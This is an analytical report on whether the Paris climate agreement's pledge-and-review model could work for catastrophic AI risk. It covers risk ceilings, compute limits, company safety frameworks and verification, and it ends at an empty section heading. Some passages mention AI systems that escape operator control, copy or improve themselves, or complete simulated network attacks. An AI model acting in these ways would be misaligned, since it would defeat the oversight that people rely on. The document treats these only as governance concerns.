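Unlike players in laboratory games, most governments have a public to worry about. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, asked 2,884 American adults in 2018 to imagine that the United States had joined the Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25%. Respondents then read that the government had passed no new laws, laws that would cut emissions by 5%, or laws that would cut them by the full 25%. Half of them also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed.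 The table shows how many approved of what the government had done.

| Government action | Approval without shaming | Approval with shaming |
|---|---|---|
| No new laws | 17% | 16% |
| 5% cut | 64% | 42% |
| 25% cut, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

Without foreign criticism, approval was only nine points higher when the government kept its whole promise than when it made a 5% cut, a fifth of what it had promised. If other countries shamed it only when it fell short, the difference was around 30 points. Shaming lowered approval of the 5% cut by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

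Apologizing and promising to do more reduced the government's loss from 22 points to eight, while a defiant reply achieved little. Whether the critics were American allies made no significant difference.

In the last row of the table, other countries criticized the government for doing too little even though it had kept its pledge, and its approval hardly changed. Shaming seems to reduce approval much more when a government breaks a pledge than when it keeps a modest one. That is less encouraging for the Paris design, because each government sets its own pledge. A 25% cut is not obviously weak, though, so criticism of a much lower target might have more effect.

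These results show how people react once they hear about foreign criticism, but many would never hear it. The reaction also matters only if the government cares about approval of its climate policy. In 2025, the Trump administration left the Agreement rather than try to defend a weak record under it.

### What negotiators and scientists expect

Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022), in *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, surveyed 829 climate negotiators and IPCC scientists from more than 150 countries. They asked how ambitious each country's pledge was, given its economic strength, and how likely the country was to deliver it.

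The experts rated the boldest pledges as the most credible, although theory suggests that bolder promises should be harder to keep. They ranked European pledges first for both boldness and credibility. Among the major emitters they compared, the United States and Brazil ranked last for credibility. The quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the differences in credibility than any other factor, while the costs and benefits of cutting emissions had no statistically significant effect.

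The team completed the survey in 2020, and Lumkowsky told Inside Climate News in *Is the Paris Agreement Working?* that the low American score was partly due to the first Trump administration's policies. He thought the country might score higher in a new survey because President Biden had since made another pledge. The United States later abandoned that pledge as well, so the experts' doubts were well founded.

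David Victor, the study's lead author, concluded that the framework of the Agreement "is working pretty well". The survey doesn't really support this, because it only shows which countries have believable pledges. A country with capable institutions and worried voters might have made and kept the same promises without any review.

In a second study of these experts, 77% supported using the transparency reports to compare countries' efforts, and 57% expected naming and shaming to have a substantial effect on their own country's climate policy. Those who expected the largest effect came mostly from democracies with good institutions and ambitious targets. The researchers thought shaming would probably work least well in countries without strong democratic institutions, including China.

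Review may therefore have the most influence on the governments that need it least. Emily Carlton, who co-wrote the study, offers a reasonable defense, quoted by UC San Diego. She argues that even motivated governments can slip, and that European policymakers could easily have returned to coal after Russia invaded Ukraine but did not. The experts wanted scientists and neutral bodies such as the UN to do the shaming. But those organizations depend on governments' cooperation and seldom criticize them by name, so the shaming is left to campaign groups and the media.

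### Ten years of projections

People who argue that the Agreement works most often cite the fall in projected warming. In Dubai, governments recognized that the outlook had improved from about 4°C before the Agreement, "according to some projections", to 2.1–2.8°C if countries fully carried out their NDCs. The latest estimate, which also assumes they do so, is about 2.6°C.

Most of the improvement came early. Climate Action Tracker finds that climate action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years", with good and bad decisions cancelling each other out. Its projection of warming under current policies was 2.6°C from 2021 to 2024 and is now 2.7°C, mostly because of updated data. Its projection under the 2030 and 2035 targets did not change in the past year, even though the round of new pledges closed. The first complete run of the cycle, from stocktake to new NDCs, therefore had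 almost no visible effect on expected warming.

Three things could explain the earlier fall: changes in how analysts make projections, cheaper renewable energy, and the Agreement itself.

The comparison with 4°C exaggerates the progress, because the older projections left out promises that the newer ones count. Projected warming has fallen by only 0.4–0.9°C since UNEP's projections for the first Paris pledges, and revised methods account for part of that fall.

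Climate Action Tracker reports that clean sources met all the growth in world electricity demand in 2025 and that China and India are building renewables at record pace. Subsidies in Germany and mass production in China had already made solar panels much cheaper before the Paris Agreement was adopted in 2015. China's wind and solar target for 2035 requires it to build less each year than it already does, so the target can hardly be the reason for the current pace.

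Nobody can observe how the past decade would have gone without the Paris Agreement, so the OECD asked people to imagine it. In 2025 it collected 70 responses from government officials and 178 from other experts, most of them academics. Respondents rated their agreement with several statements from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement), with 50 as neutral.

| Statement | 2015 | 2024, with the Agreement | 2024, without it |
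|---|---|---|---|
| Officials: cutting emissions is a priority in my country | 66 | 84 | 51 |
| Officials: my country's policies are stringent | 46 | 70 | 41 |
| Other experts: cutting emissions is an international priority | 63 | 65 | 45 |
| Other experts: policies are stringent internationally | 36 | 52 | 32 |

Both groups credited the Agreement with a large effect, but the outside experts thought it mainly prevented a decline in priority. They also credited it with stricter policies, although fewer than a fifth of them clearly agreed that the world's policies are stringent today. Support for the ratchet and peer pressure specifically was modest, with average scores between 61 and 73 across the two groups.

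This is weak evidence, because the officials were judging their own governments and many respondents have built careers around the treaty. *A Decade of National Climate Action* (2025), from the research network DDP, uses analysis by the network's experts in 21 countries and also finds that the Agreement has had a real effect. Some of the best evidence comes from another survey experiment by Tingley and Tomz, summarized by the OECD. Americans' support for emissions policies was 14–29 percentage points higher when they read that the country had joined the Agreement, but only if the costs were moderate.

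The Agreement and cheap technology also reinforced each other, since a common goal gave investors some confidence that demand for clean energy would last. Their effects can't be separated precisely, but falling costs probably explain more of the real improvement than the treaty does. The treaty probably contributed most by getting nearly every country to set targets and pass laws in its first years. There is little sign so far that review has strengthened those targets.

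### The collapse in Antalya

When governments met for COP31 in November 2026, they knew that the new pledges fell well short of the temperature goal. They could have used the conference to ask for more, but it became the longest COP in history and ended without its main political statement, the "Antalya pact".

Turkey and Australia, which presided jointly, released the final drafts in the early hours of Sunday 22 November, when many delegates had already left. According to Carbon Brief, the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung, relying partly on unnamed sources, give the side of the countries willing to adopt it. They write that the EU claimed 130 countries supported a reference to a "roadmap" for moving away from fossil fuels, but that groups including more than 100 developing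 countries did not support it. Many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact even though they found it weak on finance.

In both accounts, the fight was over fossil fuels. Moving away from them was the best-known conclusion of the 2023 stocktake, and all parties accepted it in Dubai. Three years later, they could not agree to restate it, let alone plan how to carry it out.

The cycle continued despite the failure, because biennial reports, expert reviews and new NDCs are treaty obligations that do not depend on a yearly political statement. Governments also adopted many smaller decisions in Antalya, including limited ones on supporting countries hit by climate disasters and helping workers through the energy transition. But they did not agree on their program for speeding up emissions cuts, and postponed it.

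They also failed to agree on how the talks should make decisions. Since the 1990s, parties have worked under draft rules of procedure that leave out the rule on voting, because they never agreed on what majority it should require. They decide by consensus by default, and changing that would also require consensus. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, expressed "deep disappointment" at the outcome and spoke of "scope to improve, modernise and reform" the process.

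When decisions require consensus, governments can block a text for being too weak as well as for being too strong. In Antalya, the EU and its allies preferred no text to one that did not mention fossil fuels. That may have been defensible, since a bland statement would have suggested that the pledges were adequate, but it left the conference with no joint response to them.

Some countries went ahead without the rest. About 80 signed up to a goal of meeting 35% of the world's final energy use with electricity by 2035, and growing coalitions backed roadmaps for moving away from fossil fuels. Such groups don't need unanimity, but unlike Nordhaus's club, they put no pressure on countries that stay out. The second stocktake, in 2028, will again need the agreement of every government, including those with the weakest pledges.

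## Setting a ceiling on AI risk and a unit to pledge in

Climate negotiators share a temperature limit and a way of counting tons of greenhouse gas. To copy the Paris design for catastrophic AI risk, states would have to agree on a maximum level of risk and a unit for their individual pledges.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Governments worry about much the same dangers. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), lists four: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot predict or control. Catastrophic AI risk here means the chance that one of these dangers causes harm on a very large scale.

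There is no agreement on how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). The company xAI sets it at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about harms such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The AI company Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) generally reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats.

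A million deaths is 20,000 times the figure in the state laws. A limit of 0.1% a year might be too strict to meet for an event that kills 50 people, but it would be recklessly high for human extinction.

### A yearly probability

Other dangerous industries state their limits as probabilities. The US aviation regulator allows a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) calculates that this is once in 114,155 years for a single plane in constant use. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

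The numbers suggested for AI are far apart. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. According to PC Gamer, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, thinks people would accept an extinction risk closer to 1 in 100 million a year. These harms are very different, but regulators disagree even about a single kind of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which reviews practice in other industries, cites limits ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year for accidents that kill 1,000 people.

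Some regulators also lower the allowed probability of an accident faster than its death toll rises. The Dutch nuclear rule limits an accident with 10 deaths to a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, and divides that limit by N² for an accident with N times as many deaths. The limit for a million deaths is therefore 1 in a quadrillion per year, which no AI developer could show that it met.

In early 2025, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, no developer had explicitly stated a probability and a severity for the total risk it would accept. xAI's policy gives the severity but describes the probability only as "non-trivial".

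### A list of forbidden capabilities

A ceiling could instead list capabilities that no AI system may have. *AI risk thresholds*, which the Centre for Future Generations wrote for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, proposed interim thresholds of this kind. They cover a model's ability to help synthesize biological agents, copy itself, and alter and improve its own code, and they also cap the computing power used in training. Experts would turn the descriptions into numbers where they could, and governments would update the thresholds regularly. Each country would set up its own body and decide how to apply the thresholds, but all countries would share the same ones.

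Developers already use capability thresholds, mostly as triggers for extra safeguards, but it is hard to tell when a model has crossed one. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues suggest a test in which the model attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps. A model crosses their lowest threshold if it completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a fixed amount of computing. Two models released in April 2026 have done this, GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so models had crossed the threshold before the paper proposed it in July. The paper intends the threshold as a trigger, so this matters little for its purpose, but models would already have exceeded a ceiling set at the same level.

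### A limit on training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals and finds that most rely on training compute. The table gives a selection of proposals, with two thresholds from a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work toward AI much smarter than humans.

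| Rule or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's draft UN treaty | 10²¹ | International restrictions |
| MIRI draft, lower threshold | 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft, upper threshold | 10²⁴ | A ban |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Duties to test models, reduce risks and report incidents |
| Biden administration's order (2023) | 10²⁶ | A duty to notify the government |
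| Strategic Foresight Group | 10²⁶–10²⁷ | Closer scrutiny, if capabilities are also well beyond earlier models |

The highest figure is a million times the lowest, partly because the thresholds serve different purposes. The EU's threshold identifies models for closer attention but doesn't prohibit any. MIRI's upper threshold is a ceiling, and it is low enough that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, used four to five times as much training compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who present the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They set the ceiling low because they think setting it too high would be a much worse mistake.

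Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, a conditional AI safety treaty, falls between the two. It leaves national AI safety institutes to choose and revise a compute threshold, and developers above it would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, the states would have to make sure its development paused. The threshold would determine which models the institutes examine, but the ceiling on risk would be their judgment of what is "unacceptable", a term the treaty leaves undefined.

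### What AI risk has in common with carbon

A carbon budget works because people can measure emissions, warming rises almost in proportion to them, and a ton counts the same whoever emits it. Contributions to AI risk are much harder to measure, and the risk is much less proportional to them.

Expert opinion is the closest thing to a measurement of the overall risk. Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. For 18 of 24 AI risks, the panel's average estimate was at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments continued their existing practices. The estimate for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, or about 4.7% a year, which is 47 times a ceiling of 0.1% a year. Saeri and colleagues say these numbers summarize belief and are not calibrated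 frequencies.

Nobody can add up the risks either, because the total depends on how far the categories overlap. Even with practical safeguards in place, the experts put each of the 24 risks above 5%. If each were exactly 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71% if the risks were independent and 5% if they all described the same event. Some categories clearly overlap, because an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits at least two of them.

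Waiting wouldn't show whether the risk is above the ceiling either. Ten years would pass without a catastrophe 99% of the time if the true chance were 0.1% a year, and 90% of the time if it were 1% a year. States could therefore be far over their ceiling for a decade without a catastrophe to reveal it, whereas a breach of the Paris limit eventually appears in the temperature record.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains why better estimates are hard to make. There are few past incidents to learn from, and nobody has a good understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the people who might misuse them. A binding limit would add an incentive to produce low estimates. The paper therefore recommends using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, but not as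 the sole basis for any decision.

Some parts of the problem are easier to measure. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues calculate:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They add this up across types of attack and subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. The result could serve as a common unit for different kinds of misuse, much as CO2 equivalent does for different gases. In their cyber example, to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to a model like Mythos Preview to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. That implies public release would cause about $67 billion a year in extra harm.

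But the calculation starts from an estimate of $500 billion for all cybercrime, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That range alone means the $67 billion could be anywhere from $13 billion to $133 billion, and the paper's other inputs are largely its authors' judgment. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number. So the unit works better for frequent crimes than for the rare disasters that a ceiling is meant to prevent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly warns that relying only on probabilities biases attention toward the dangers that happen to have meaningful estimates.

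AI also has no equivalent of the nearly linear relationship between emissions and warming. In the simulated network attack, models that completed an average of 11 to 16 of the 32 steps never finished. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, but one finished in two of its ten attempts and the other in six. Luck may explain some of that difference. Still, steady gains in capability seem to make no difference to the final result for a while and then a large one.

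### Five developers and one ceiling

Small probabilities add up, at least roughly. Suppose states agree on a ceiling of 0.1% a year and the world has five developers whose risks are independent. The exact total is one minus the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe, which is close to the sum of the five risks when each risk is small.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe at each developer | Total |
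|---|---|
| All five at 0.02% | 0.10% |
| One at 1%, four at 0.02% | 1.08% |
| One at 1%, four at zero | 1.00% |
| One at 0.5%, four at 0.02% | 0.58% |

If one developer's risk is 1% and the other four keep theirs to 0.02% each, the total is about 1.1%. Shutting down those four would lower the total only to 1%, still ten times the ceiling. Halving the one developer's risk would lower the total about six times as much as shutting down the other four.

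In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett separates international goods that depend on the combined efforts of all states from those that depend on the states that contribute least. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, gives climate change as an example of the first kind, since a country like Monaco emits too little to affect the result. Eradicating polio is the second kind, because it can succeed only if every country takes part.

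The five developers' risks add up to a total, as countries' carbon emissions do, but the risks can be much more uneven. If one country emits 10 million tons too much, others can usually cut 10 million more. The four careful developers together have only 0.08 percentage points of risk to give up, so they cannot offset a fifth that is 0.98 points over its share. The more the worst participant's risk exceeds everyone else's, the more a problem of total effort behaves like polio eradication, which depends on the weakest participant.

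Some AI risk is less uneven. AI-assisted cybercrime consists of many attacks that each cause limited damage, so every developer's safeguards reduce the total. But one failure is enough to start a pandemic from an engineered virus or to release an AI system that nobody can control. For those dangers, the participant with the weakest safeguards matters most, among those able to build or obtain a system that could cause them.

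Companies also make this argument. In its safety framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote, Google DeepMind expects society to be effectively protected only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". It still promises to follow the stricter recommendations where it is confident that its relevant competitors are doing so. That resembles a conditional pledge, but it depends on other developers' conduct instead of money.

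The table supports the argument for a developer at 0.02%, whose withdrawal would hardly change the total, but not for the one at 1%. Since nobody can measure each developer's risk, every developer can believe it is one of the four careful ones.

The assumption that risks from different developers are independent is also optimistic. A hurried release by one AI company can push its rivals to hurry as well, whereas a ton of CO2 emitted in Brazil doesn't increase the emissions of a factory in Japan. If several companies share a flawed training method, their models may fail in the same way at the same time. A pledge by one state could therefore lower or raise the risk in another, which makes it hard to say how much any single pledge contributes.

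Many developers avoid stating total risk. Instead they assess "marginal risk", the amount a new model adds to a baseline, which may be their own last model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline moves, total risk can rise without anyone noticing. If each release may be 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6 even though each one passes. Climate pledges to cut emissions relative to a government's own forecast have a similar weakness.

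### Counting compute instead of risk

Supporters of compute limits reply that states don't need to measure risk if they can cap something that produces it. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and Scholefield and colleagues quote an argument that compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and the supply chain that makes them is concentrated. Scher and colleagues would confine clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to monitored sites. A state could pledge in FLOP or in chips, and other states would at least know what it had promised.

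This is a good answer to the problem of measurement, but the same amount of compute produces more capable models over time. A ton of CO2 causes about as much warming in 2040 as in 2026, while developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Anthropic's policy uses a threefold yearly gain in efficiency as an illustration. At that rate, a model trained at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would be as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is well above the EU's threshold. To hold capabilities level, states would have to lower the limit by two-thirds every year, to about 4 × 10²² FLOP after three years.

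Proposals do allow the number to be revised. Miotti and Wasil want states to meet at least once a year to review it, and other researchers suggest changing it as often as every couple of months. Climate negotiators have failed for more than a decade to agree on the features of a pledge, so leaving the number to technical bodies, as Scholefield and colleagues do, looks necessary. Scher and colleagues go further and would restrict research that makes training more efficient. That would address the reason the number needs revising, but ideas are much harder to count than chips.

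A training limit also misses the computing people later use to run the model. Anterola and colleagues cite tests in which giving models ten times as much text to work with during an attack improved their results by up to 59%.

Open-weight models also weaken the limit, because anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and train it further, and the developer cannot recall it. A cap agreed in 2027 would do nothing about a dangerous model published in 2026. It is also unclear whose pledge should cover the harm if a company trains a model in one country and a criminal uses it in another. Climate accounts assign the emissions from exported coal to the country that burns it. The same rule for open-weight models would assign the harm to the country where the criminal used the model, which was the least able to prevent it.

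Finally, most compute proposals limit each training run rather than the total across runs, so they would allow ten runs that each fall just under the threshold. A carbon budget, by contrast, limits total emissions.

### Who would divide the ceiling, and how

There are precedents for dividing a risk limit, but they come from within a single authority and don't involve parties that can refuse their share. The US aviation regulator once set separate limits of 30 in a million for flying debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" for an AI system, split among its data, hardware and models. It notes that one part can exceed its share while the total stays within budget, if another is under its share.

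Dividing a ceiling among states would raise the same kind of arguments about fair shares as dividing carbon emissions did. The United States and China would face these arguments if, for example, the ceiling were 0.1% and three of the five developers were American and two were Chinese.

| | Equal per person | Current shares |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.004% | 0.06% |
| China | 0.017% | 0.04% |
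| India | 0.018% | 0 |
| All other countries | 0.061% | 0 |

Equal shares would require the American developers to cut their risk by 93%, while India could use its allowance or sell it. Shares based on current risk would reward the countries that built the technology first. The case for equal shares is weaker than it is for carbon, because people need energy to escape poverty and nobody needs a share of catastrophic risk, although many countries want the benefits that come with it. Historical responsibility, a major issue in climate disputes, would matter little for AI. CO2 emitted in 1950 is still warming the planet, but the AI risk from a past year is over if it caused no catastrophe, unless a developer has left a dangerous model in circulation.

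The proposals differ on who should set the limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* prefers regulators to companies because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives. Scholefield and colleagues choose the safety institutes, while Scher and colleagues want an executive council that starts with the United States and China. All of the proposals would apply a common standard to every developer or training run, as aviation regulators do for every flight hour, rather than divide a total among countries.

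Holding every developer to the same standard is probably more sensible, since having more people doesn't give a country a good claim to run a more dangerous laboratory. But states would decide much less for themselves than they do under the Paris Agreement, and the standard wouldn't limit the total risk. If fifty developers each met the 0.02% standard, the combined risk would be about 1% a year, ten times the ceiling. Someone would then have to tighten the standard for everyone or refuse new developers, and countries that entered the field late would object that the first five had used up all the permitted risk.

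## National AI pledges, their checking and who must join

If states cannot agree on how to divide a limit on AI risk among themselves, they could let each government write its own pledge, as they did for emissions. Several writers have proposed modelling an AI agreement on the Paris Agreement, but they would copy different parts of it.

### Who wants a Paris Agreement for AI

Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, last updated in February 2025, accepts that self-set targets attract members but let them free-ride, and that governments may hesitate to criticize others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. The essay notes that most experts who compare climate and AI prefer an expert body like the IPCC to a treaty, though it suggests a broad agreement could have symbolic value.

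*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, an August 2026 paper from the National University of Singapore, proposes copying more of the Paris design. It combines voluntary commitments, peer accountability and shared goals, because a binding global treaty "may be untenable". States would phase in the AI agreement, with separate layers for different domains and technical help for developing countries.

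In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, also from August 2026, the former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio proposes keeping the Paris Agreement's voluntary commitments and regular updates, and adding testing, limits and verification from nuclear arms control. Her plan would also have political bodies "capable of imposing consequences when commitments are ignored", which the Paris Agreement lacks.

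Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, published by the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, takes bank regulation as the model. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. The AI version has three layers:

- a narrow binding core for loss of control and for biological, cyber or military misuse, covering only the most advanced systems
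- voluntary cooperation on test methods, incident reports and documentation
- national discretion over everything else

The core would apply to systems based on what they can do, regardless of who built them, and Stauffacher thinks this makes it possible for rivals to negotiate. But most countries have no frontier developers, and 118 are party to none of the major AI governance initiatives. Stauffacher expects them to refuse to join unless they also get access to the technology. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for restraint, and many poorer countries think the nuclear powers kept their side of the bargain badly.

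Proposals that focus more on catastrophe keep less of the Paris design. Palacio and Stauffacher both write mainly about dangers that cross borders, and neither would leave those dangers to voluntary pledges.

Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, thinks AI diplomats should avoid repeating the climate talks. Those talks took 21 years of annual conferences to produce an agreement whose emissions cuts are not binding. Perlo wants governments to start drafting binding text before they are certain of the risks, so that it is ready if they need it. The AI summit held in Paris in February 2025 moved away from binding commitments, and the United States and Britain did not sign even its mild declaration.

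### The binding alternative

Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed of the binding proposals, a draft treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. They assume that the United States and China will not trust each other, so most of the treaty concerns verification.

Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would first locate existing AI chips, using sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory onward. Owners would have to move any large cluster into a monitored facility, where inspectors with physical access would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. To check compliance with the accompanying limits on research, governments would interview scientists and protect whistleblowers. The proposal describes this as feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have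 the necessary skills. Members could sanction violators and, if that failed, act to disrupt the project.

Scher and colleagues rejected the idea of letting owners declare their chips voluntarily, because some owners would refuse and the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some. This is a serious objection to copying the Paris reporting system. If a country understates its emissions by 5%, warming will be slightly worse than expected, but one hidden cluster could be enough to train the model that the treaty is meant to prevent.

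The treaty's authors concede that it would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist, so they propose stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. A round of national pledges could serve as the first stage. But the process could stall there, as the climate talks have over the features of NDCs.

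### What became of the companies' promises

The closest thing to a trial of self-declared AI pledges comes from companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records promises that developers made in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. Each company promised to assess its models, set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish a safety framework. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. As with NDCs, signatories chose the content of their own pledges within a shared format.

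By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories. Two of the eight had published something narrower. IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In July 2026, more than two years after Seoul, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still listed Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and the French company Mistral as signatories without a published framework. The 60% filing rate is well below that of the 2035 climate pledges, which about 86% of parties have submitted.

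*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the 12 published documents on 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have promised much more.

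The wording of the companies' commitments is a bigger problem than their scores. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", so it is hard to tell whether they have kept a commitment. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it accepts.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns on AI risk and its grades involve judgment, but anyone can check the changes by comparing the old and new versions of a company's framework. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support one. But they would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped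 at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None has said what would trigger the pause or who would decide.

Earlier promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 had mixed results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. The forum publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments, which may explain the gap, but its members are also among the largest and richest developers. Climate experts similarly expect countries with capable institutions to keep their pledges.

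**The Hiroshima reports.** The G7 group of rich democracies has a reporting system for AI developers that resembles the Paris transparency reports. Since February 2025, organizations have been able to answer 39 questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. The system sets no targets. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 reports filed by late November 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported, but Meta, xAI and Mistral had not. Participants must be based in a country tied to certain OECD arrangements, which seems to exclude Chinese developers.

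The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practice, one focused on specific models, and ten did both. Most did not clearly separate an organization's current practices from its plans, and few gave error rates or test results. Bogen and colleagues found the answers hard to verify or compare, but saw some value in the reporting because it made companies clarify who was responsible for what. Companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps, and participants in a University of Tokyo study objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. China made much the same complaint about comparing NDCs.

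The OECD launched version 2.0 in May, with different questions for model developers and other organizations (OECD, 2026). More than 50 organizations have pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP. That is good for general transparency, but the number of participants is a poor measure of progress on catastrophic risk, because most of them contribute nothing to that risk.

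### How AI differs from climate

An AI agreement could start with far fewer members than the Paris Agreement. The Future of Life Institute assesses nine leading developers, of which five are American, three Chinese and one French. The United States and China therefore have authority over eight of the nine, and they could negotiate without the consensus of nearly 200 parties.

But the United States and China each matter much more to an AI agreement than any one country does to the climate agreement. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, projected warming in 2100 rose by less than a tenth of a degree. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped developing advanced AI, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch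 up. These are rough guesses based on the gaps between models at the time, but a major power that stayed out could still cancel most of what the others' restraint achieved.

Secrecy also makes AI pledges hard to check. Outsiders can estimate a country's CO2 from its fuel use without trusting its government. But AI companies train models in data centers that also do other work, use the models internally before releasing them, and treat their methods as trade secrets. Governments add military secrecy, and Palacio warns that the American and Chinese fear of falling behind encourages it. An independent tracker can grade what a company publishes, but it often needs the company's help to learn more, and four of the nine developers did not answer the institute's survey. Inspectors could count chips if states let them in, but they would also need access to the models to check whether safeguards work.

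A five-year cycle would be much too slow. If training efficiency keeps tripling every year, a compute limit set in 2026 will be 243 times looser by 2031. A single invention can also make efficiency jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

Companies already revise their promises far more often than governments do. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023, five of them since February 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Frequent updates make sense when models change within months, but they give a company more chances to loosen a commitment without much notice.

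The Paris cycle relies on weak first pledges being survivable. Five years of unchanged emissions adds about a tenth of a degree of warming, and governments can then make new pledges. States would also have time to learn from AI-assisted cybercrime, because each incident provides evidence for the next round. But a single catastrophic AI failure might leave no chance to revise the pledges, so states would have to get the limit on that risk roughly right the first time.

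### A sample national pledge

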